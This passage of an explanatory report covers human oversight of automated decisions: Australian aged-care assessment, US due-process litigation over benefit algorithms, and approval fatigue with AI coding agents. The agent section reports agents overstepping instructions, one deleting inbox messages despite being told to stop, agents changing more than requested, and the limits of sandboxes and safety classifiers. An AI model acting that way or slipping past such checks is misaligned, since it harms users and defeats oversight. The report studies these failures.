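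The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 despite Labor's opposition. Egan (2026) reported that day, in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, that Rae had promised a different form of human oversight. Assessment organisations could refer cases to the head of the department if the tool had not captured a person's needs. The Inspector-General thought this fell well short of human override. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the petition's organiser accuses the government of blocking it there.

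In August the Senate also backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion could not compel the government to act.

According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two Robodebt inquiry recommendations, on explaining and auditing automated decisions. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, since a formula may be simple enough to check but unavailable to outsiders. The department published information about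 the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce results.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The investigation supports the complaint that assessors cannot correct the tool's errors, but it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

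In November, a Senate committee inquiring into Support at Home also recommended allowing human override, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says this interim report calls for immediate legislative change. The government instead expects to open its review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

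### What override would repair

Assessors are better placed to catch errors than the mid-Atlantic bail judges were. They have met or spoken to the applicant, can spend three hours assessing a complex case, and have notes containing facts that the algorithm ignores. In these respects they resemble Allegheny County's call screeners. An assessor who has watched a man with dementia leave the stove on can see that a class meant for someone independent doesn't suit him.

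The bill would let assessors correct only results that are too low. This protects applicants from harsh assessors but leaves overpayments in place and can only raise costs. It could also bring back some of the regional differences that the department wanted to remove, if assessors in some areas used the power more freely than those in others.

Override would do less to correct errors caused by a badly set formula. Suppose the algorithm puts 1,000 people with dementia one class too low. Changing the formula could help all of them, but if assessors corrected 40% of the errors, 600 people would still be underfunded, including many whose results look too plausible for anyone to question.

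Override would also not create more places. The Inspector-General of Aged Care reports that 100,191 people were waiting for a continuing place at the end of March 2026. If assessors moved 1,000 of them up the queue without new funding, others would wait longer. The petition cites a finding by the television programme Four Corners that more than 4,800 people died waiting for care in 2024–25, before the government ended override.

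The dispute also bears on Green's claim that having a human reviewer reduces scrutiny of the algorithm. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments with earlier versions of the tool in 2024–25. The political fight came after override ended, and within a year it had led to an Ombudsman's report, partial publication of the algorithm and a promise of independent review. This fits Green's argument. However, the government changed the funding classes, the fees and the law at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the anger was about override.

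A restored override could still provide the reassurance that Green describes. Ministers already defend the tool by citing assessors' involvement, and their defence would be stronger if assessors could change its results. The exceptional-circumstances route is riskier, because few cases may get through it and the department could present the low number as proof that the algorithm works. Publishing the reasons for overrides and referrals would make that harder. If assessors wanted a higher class for 30% of people with dementia but only 5% of everyone else, the independent reviewers would have good reason to examine how the formula treats dementia.

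## US court cases on automated benefit and fraud decisions

Americans who lose benefits because of a faulty algorithm often go to court. They argue that the state denied them due process, the guarantee of fair procedure that Eric Loomis also invoked. The guarantee covers property, and a benefit counts as property if the law entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to receive it. Before taking the benefit away, the state must generally notify the recipient, explain its reasons and let her respond to someone impartial. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials end welfare payments, because people who live on them may be unable to wait for an appeal.

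Other benefits can require less. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake, such as money for rent;
- the risk that the current procedure will take it by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Supreme Court ruled against George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had ended without a hearing. It reasoned that such decisions relied mostly on doctors' written reports, so a hearing beforehand would prevent few mistakes, and that he could have a full hearing afterwards.

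The second factor, how many mistakes an extra safeguard would prevent, is also the central question about human review. A reviewer helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds, and other safeguards may prevent more. Suppose software stops 1,000 payments a month, 100 of them by mistake. A reviewer who catches 20% of the mistakes restores 20 payments. If a clear letter prompts half of the people wrongly affected to send proof, it restores 50 and probably costs less. A judge applying *Mathews* could reasonably prefer the letter, though courts seldom have figures this precise.

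### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could accuse someone of fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting the money without any employee examining the case. Two rulings in a lawsuit by people it accused describe the process. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in December 2020, and the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court issued *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* in 2023. Much of the detail comes from Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in the appeal.

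1. A former employer objected to a claim, or MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and wages. It searched six years of records.
2. MiDAS sent a questionnaire that never mentioned fraud. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "No". Another asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits. It offered eight answers, none of which was that she met the conditions.
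3. Three of those answers, including "I needed the money", produced a finding of fraud. So did a failure to reply within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper mail. Four answers produced a demand for repayment without a finding of fraud, and only "Other" took the case out of the automated process.
4. MiDAS issued the finding, usually at night, and sent three letters in separate envelopes. The person had 30 days to appeal.
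5. If she did not appeal or pay, the state intercepted her tax refunds and then took money from her wages.

Some mismatches came from averaging income, as Robodebt did, but over a shorter period. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS divided the total by 13 weeks. In Batchelder's example, a woman draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the January weeks when she had no job.

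The penalty for fraud was up to four times the benefits, with interest of 1% a month. Most states charged penalties of 10–15%, according to Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and senior official at the agency. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, because it concluded that she had quit her job voluntarily.

Most of the automated findings came after the accused person failed to reply, according to a US Department of Labor investigation that Batchelder cites. Many of the people accused had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to expect a letter. Thousands of letters came back undelivered. The determination letters gave a phone number, but state auditors found that the agency had not answered more than 90% of the calls to it. People who appealed arrived at their hearings with no information about why MiDAS had accused them.

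### How often the findings were wrong

Critics usually cite an error rate of 93%. It came from an early state review of 22,427 cases out of about 53,600, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered the findings that nobody had appealed:

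| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for wholly automated findings because it covers many more cases. It measures errors about fraud only. In most of the reversals, the agency still thought that the person had received money she was not entitled to, but concluded that she had not meant to cheat. MiDAS could not judge intent, which decided whether someone owed the penalty.

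The 44% figure is relevant to the critique of human oversight, but it is weaker evidence than either side might claim. The reversal rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, though this may be because investigators received different cases, perhaps with stronger evidence of fraud. The review also counted only the fraud findings investigators made, not the accusations they dropped, so the share of wrong accusations they caught cannot be calculated from it.

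The published figures are consistent with investigators stopping most of the false accusations they received or none of them. Suppose the accusations they received were as unreliable as the computer's own findings, with 85 of every 100 wrong. If investigators kept all 15 sound accusations and 44% of their findings were wrong, they must have let about 12 false accusations through and stopped the other 73, or 86%. But if only 44% of the accusations they received were wrong and they approved them all, they stopped no false accusations.

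Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made thousands of fraud findings with some staff involvement that it could not defend two years later. According to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reviewed 14,454 such cases by May 2017 and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. An investigator who accepted the average as evidence would repeat the software's error even if she read the file carefully.

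Some of these reversals may have cleared people who did commit fraud. The Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate. A reversal could therefore mean only that the evidence was inadequate. This is still a serious due process failure, because the state had imposed a heavy penalty without adequate evidence.

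### Examiners who followed the same rules

MiDAS used "logic trees", fixed rules that led from each answer to a result. Staff who decided cases by hand used the same trees. If someone did not return the questionnaire, the rules required a finding of fraud, whether a computer or an examiner applied them.

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs sued Fast Enterprises (FAST), which had configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions, which had managed the project. The companies argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases, so automation had not injured those people. Judge David Lawson rejected this argument in the 2020 ruling. He wrote that the agency's rules had compelled the results, and that the plaintiffs also complained about poor notice, which did not depend on who made the decision.

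The records also raised doubts about how much the examiners had done. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had found Kristen Mendyk guilty of fraud. But the steps that decided and closed her cases were labelled "batch", the software's term for automatic processing. These steps took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. To prove human involvement, an organisation needs better evidence than an employee's later reading of the file.

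CSG originally proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner make it, but an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh for claimants. Examiners could have accepted an accusation on their own but not rejected one, so agreeing would have been easier. Review can still be useful under such a rule, since Allegheny County's call screeners also needed a supervisor's approval to decline some investigations and still caught many faulty scores. But the screeners had the family's original records, while a Michigan examiner might have had only an averaged wage and an unanswered letter.

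The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015. In September, a Department of Labor official warned that an automated system may not make such findings, and that the agency must fully investigate each case and let the accused person rebut the allegations before making one. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, replied that staff had found no such limit in the rules, according to the 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. In November 2015, the department formally found a violation of federal law.

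A separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a court-approved settlement in which the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. The legislature then wrote human review into state law. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* describes a ban on penalties for a "computer identified discrepancy" unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of an intentional violation, so a signature alone is not enough. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer said people still called him every day with similar problems, though his calls cannot show how common errors were.

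### Bauserman and the right to damages

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of owing $19,910 in benefits, penalties and interest. He protested online and on time, but a hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, the agency read the information he had submitted, declared its findings void and returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

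He and others sued for damages in the state's Court of Claims. Most of the litigation was about whether they could sue at all:

- In 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case as too late.
- In 2019 the state Supreme Court revived it for people who had sued within six months of first losing property. Bauserman qualified, but another named plaintiff, Karl Williams, did not.
- In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people can seek money from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an older test and found no right to damages in this case.

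The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, and payments were due within about two months, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That averages nearly $6,700 each before any deductions.

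Michigan Public (2023) reported that the agency has acknowledged about 40,000 false accusations. The settlement therefore covered fewer than one in ten of the people accused. It was limited to people who had lost money without a chance to be heard, and the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that the 2019 ruling on deadlines had reduced the number further. Others had never paid anything or could get refunds elsewhere. After its own review, the agency began returning more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed.

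The 2022 ruling may matter more than the money because it lets people in later cases sue the state itself, which makes officials' personal immunity less important.

In a newer Michigan case, more than 23,000 people said that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had demanded repayment of pandemic-era benefits before checking whether they had appealed. The Court of Claims approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). The agency agreed not to collect until people have used up their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver. This rule would have protected Bauserman's tax refund even without improvements to MiDAS.

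### Cahoo, immunity and the vendors

Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sued three contractors and 19 agency staff in federal court in March 2017, hoping to represent everyone accused of fraud through MiDAS. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals let their due process claim continue. It treated the case as a sudden loss of benefits, which *Goldberg* clearly forbids without a prior hearing.

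Lawson then refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, because the outcome could depend on which notices each person had received. He also dismissed one plaintiff's claim and the claims against most of the officials. Evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. They lost refunds, wages or new benefits months or years later, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

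In June 2023 the appeals court ruled 2–1 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. Officials sued personally for damages are immune unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton found no earlier case showing that these notices and appeals were inadequate for people in this position. Batchelder dissented and would have let a jury decide, arguing that the harm occurred when the agency found people guilty without proper notice, not when it later took the money.

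Sutton agreed that it made no sense to let a computer program decide whether someone had intended to commit fraud, but he added that the result would have been the same if the agency's staff had handled every step. On this view, due process depends on what a person learns and can contest before losing property. Adding an examiner would not make up for inadequate notice, and due process may not require one.

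The ruling also shows how immunity can delay the development of the law. Sutton decided only that no precedent had settled whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and left the question open. So the next official who approves similar forms could make the same defence.

FAST and CSG argued that they had only done what the agency asked. The agency had written the logic trees and controlled the policy, and its witnesses testified that contractors did not draft the wording of the notices. But FAST had configured nearly all of MiDAS, and its contract made it responsible for developing letter templates. Lawson wrote that following orders was no excuse when there were many reasons to question them.

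The judge considered CSG a closer case. Advising the agency to average wages might not be enough to make a consultant liable, but CSG had also supervised the project and monitored the system's performance. In 2021 he found enough evidence for a trial on whether the companies had contributed to the harm. The claims against both were still pending when the appeals court ruled in June 2023. These decisions establish that vendors can be required to defend such a case, but they do not find the vendors liable.

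### Home care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula that Idaho's Medicaid agency used to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The formula calculated each budget from an assessor's record of the person's abilities and needs. People could appeal, but the state did not explain in its notices why a budget had fallen, and at first it treated the formula as a trade secret.

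In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula itself violated due process because its results were too unreliable. The state had discarded much of its data as incomplete or implausible before building the formula, and had not tested it adequately. The judge required a better formula, regular testing, clearer notices and help for people who could not manage an appeal alone. In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a replacement. More generous assessors could have helped some participants but could not have made the formula reliable.

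Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Nurses still visited and interviewed people, but they could no longer change the hours. Many people with severe disabilities lost care although their condition had not improved. During the litigation, lawyers discovered that the software left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy.

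Two lawsuits challenged the system on different grounds. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the agency from using the algorithm on the plaintiffs. A trial judge then struck the rule down in 2018 because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

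After the *Ledgerwood* decision, Arkansas could have readopted the same algorithm following proper public consultation, without giving nurses their discretion back. It instead chose to introduce a new assessment in 2019, in which nurses calculated hours from time standards for each task. This policy change gave nurses a larger role in the decision again, though the new system had its own critics.

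### Teachers' scores in Houston and Medicaid eligibility in Tennessee

Due process can also protect a job. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS, which compared their students' progress on tests with a statistical model's predictions. A low score could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. Managers also observed lessons and could decide whom to dismiss, but neither they nor the teachers could check the score because SAS kept its method secret.

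In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to find out whether a score contained a mistake. He rejected their broader claim that the scores were too irrational for the district to use at all. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. Managers had been able to give a score less weight, but this discretion did not solve the problem because they could not tell whether the score was correct.

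Tennessee's case involved a much larger system. The state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, introduced software from the consultancy Deloitte in 2019 to decide who qualified for coverage. The software sometimes placed people in the wrong household, used incorrect data or failed to consider every category under which someone might qualify. Staff could correct individual cases, but people often needed a lawyer's help to get a correction.

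In August 2024 a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, due process and disability law. He criticised the agency's eligibility decisions, notices and handling of hearings. By then people had been losing coverage for years, and some named plaintiffs had regained theirs only after they sued.

### What courts required

None of the judgments described here ordered an agency to put a person in charge of every automated decision. Michigan came closest, through the *Zynda* settlement and a later statute. Federal unemployment rules already required an investigation. The Michigan, Idaho, Arkansas and Tennessee cases concerned better notices or fairer hearings. The Idaho and Houston cases depended on whether anyone could examine and test the calculation. Idaho also had to replace its formula, and Arkansas had to adopt any new rule properly.

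These are a few well-known cases that the claimants mostly won, so the counts do not show how courts usually rule. The preference for notice and disclosure also reflects the law, since due process concerns a person's chance to answer the state. Even so, that preference fits Green's argument that a reviewer cannot make up for an algorithm that nobody has justified. In Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas, people took part in the process, but the rule or formula produced the errors.

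The cases also show why courts are a poor substitute for checking an algorithm before it is used. The Bauserman plaintiffs waited until 2024 to be compensated for money the state had started taking about nine years earlier. Idaho's case took about five years to reach a settlement, and Tennessee's took more than four to reach a ruling. Someone who needs help getting out of bed cannot wait years for a ruling. A temporary order can protect people sooner, as in Arkansas, but only if a lawyer understands the system early enough to ask for one.

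Settlements bring money and new procedures, but no ruling on whether the old procedures were lawful. Houston's settlement protected its own teachers but set no binding precedent for other districts that buy the same scores.

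## Approval fatigue when people confirm an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. The user is then the reviewer, but her position differs from a judge's or a caseworker's because she set the task herself, wants it finished, and may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Like a human oversight mandate, this safeguard depends on the assumption that a person who can refuse a harmful action will notice it.

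### What the user sees

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an unfamiliar program running on her laptop. The agent reads the program's files and proposes the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs the script setup.py. She sees the command, perhaps with a short explanation, and can typically allow it once, allow similar commands from now on, or refuse. If she allows it, the script runs immediately with whatever access the agent has to her files and the internet. If she refuses, the agent tries another approach or asks her what to do.

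She can't tell from the command what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and uses this command as an example of a prompt that looks routine but authorises any code hidden in the script. It links 105 of the reports to weaknesses in user review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31; some involved both.

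AI agents differ in how often they ask users to approve actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and automated review that users can barely see or control.

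### Why attention declines

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they confirm many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Security researchers studied the problem long before AI agents existed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people paid little attention to Android permission requests and often misunderstood them. Other studies found that people notice a security warning less each time they see it, an effect called habituation. An agent's requests can demand more thought than a phone app's because the agent chooses its commands as it works. The user has to judge both what a command does and whether the task needs it.

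Approval prompts also interrupt other work, since people often start on something else after handing a task to an agent. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Careful reading is hard to sustain when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts a day for 250 days, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Of the 25,000 prompts, 25 are harmful. If she misses 80% of these, she approves 20 harmful actions and stops five. To do better, she might spend 20 seconds on every prompt, or about 33 minutes a day. She would then read for more than five hours, spread over ten working days, for each harmful prompt she found. Skimming is sensible if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file, but not if the agent can delete a company's customer records.

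### How often users approve

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most data, all of it about its coding agent Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

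A high approval rate does not prove inattention. In the example above, an attentive user who refused only the 25 harmful actions would approve 99.9% of the prompts, while the user who missed 20 of them would approve 99.98%. Real users refuse far more often than either, probably because they also reject commands that are harmless but unhelpful.

To support its reading of the figure, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its single actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one to refine it.

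Users may also save their attention for the requests that matter. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves routine commands without checking them but examines deletions would have a very high approval rate and might still prevent most of the harm.

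To measure reviewers' attention directly, researchers have to show them an approval prompt that the researchers know is harmful. Anthropic reports such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

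The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have cared less than developers working on their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the fall may come from fast clickers making up more of the later responses. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that it would replace manual approval as the default. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

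### Careful reviewers and experienced users

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

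In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap could arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts, but it remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish cause. Still, it gives little reason to expect more careful review from rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which ask overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

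With experience, many users stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic data reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Over the same range, users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, up from about 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

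That strategy works only if the user notices the problem in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents for much of this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

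1. Developers judge agents mainly by speed and completed tasks, and build the screen around the agent's own process instead of what a person needs in order to assess it.
2. The user has to do her own work, follow a fast stream of plans and commands, and judge each request. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. As the agent needs her less, she loses track of what it is doing and gets less practice at the work, so she is less able to step in.
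4. Companies may count her approvals as signs of success when they evaluate or retrain the agent. The agent then produces more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and she checks even less.

The usage data fit the first two steps well. The third step extends Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, but the evidence for it is thinner, and some comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The decline that Anthropic measured happened within a session, so it may be tiredness, which a break can cure, rather than a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a possibility and give no measurements of it in a working agent.

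Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, but a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations might solve the problem, but explanations can increase unjustified trust, and no screen design prevents the fatigue of a long session. The third is that agents might become so reliable that nobody needs to supervise them, but nobody has demonstrated this, and training an agent on the preferences of tired users would reward it for whatever tired users like.

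The reply that users adapt is the weakest. Experienced users have clearly changed how they supervise agents, but no one has shown whether their new habits catch more or less harm than their old ones.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, and separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. Employers could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. A company with a team of reviewers could do all this, but a developer working alone has no one to rotate with. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

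### Asking less often

If repetition wears people down, one remedy is to ask for approval only for actions with serious consequences. Yan's experiment tested two ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

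One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act.

| Who decided what to ask about | Average number of prompts | Share of excessive actions blocked | Average time spent, including setting rules |
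|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked every time | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not make people more discerning. In the group with the AI model, participants decided on all seven excessive actions themselves and still approved nearly half. But eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have already answered hundreds.

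The standing rules did worst because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. That approval rate is partly a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those prompts, but selection can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable. Excessive actions also aren't necessarily harmful. For example, most participants in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight.

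When an agent asks for approval less often, the user may miss a harmful action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered all commands in a programming language such as Python, which an agent can use to do almost anything.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

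A developer can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and which internet addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that both limits are necessary because an agent with open internet access could send out any private file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the internet.

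This protection works even when nobody is paying attention, and it also suits people who can't judge a command. Anthropic decided that office workers shouldn't have to interpret programming commands, so its agent for them, Claude Cowork, runs code inside a separate virtual machine.

In Claude Code, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. The same reduction would leave the user in the earlier example with 4,000 prompts a year. If those prompts still included all 25 harmful actions and she still missed 80% of those actions, she would approve 20, as before. Harm would fall only if the sandbox blocked some of the harmful actions or she read the remaining prompts more carefully.

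Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent can still leak data through any connection it is allowed to use and damage project files it is allowed to edit. Strict limits also stop the agent from doing useful work, so people loosen them. Several developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, which is reasonable only as long as the agent cannot get outside it.

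### Letting software screen the actions

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each risky action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

In an early test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In the later study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. At a miss rate of 17%, about four of the 25 harmful actions in the example would get through instead of 20, and the classifier would wrongly block about 100 harmless ones. But the 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action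 or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted. Like an override rate, these figures don't measure whether the classifier blocked the right actions.

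A classifier can repeat the same mistake for everyone who uses it, whereas tired people's mistakes are scattered. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Screening also takes the user further from the work, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, but makes it harder to blame her for an action she never saw. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

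### Undoing actions and reviewing plans or results

A missed error matters less if the user can reverse it. Programmers already keep earlier versions of their files in version control software, which is partly why auto mode lets Claude edit project files without screening. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible. The case for relying on reversibility rests more on common sense than on measurement. Users can't undo some actions, such as leaking a password, and a backup helps only if the user discovers the damage before the backup expires.

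Reviewing a plan requires one decision where step-by-step approval might require 50, and users' readiness to reject plans suggests they read them. But plan review adds the risk that the agent will depart from the plan after the user has approved it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested.

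Reviewing the finished work can stop harm that nobody caught earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how the maintainer of a public software project refused malicious code that an agent had submitted during one of the institute's tests. But in the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. An agent may also have deleted a file or exposed a password without leaving any trace in the code. A log of its actions could reveal that, but only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

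## Making agencies justify an algorithm before they use it

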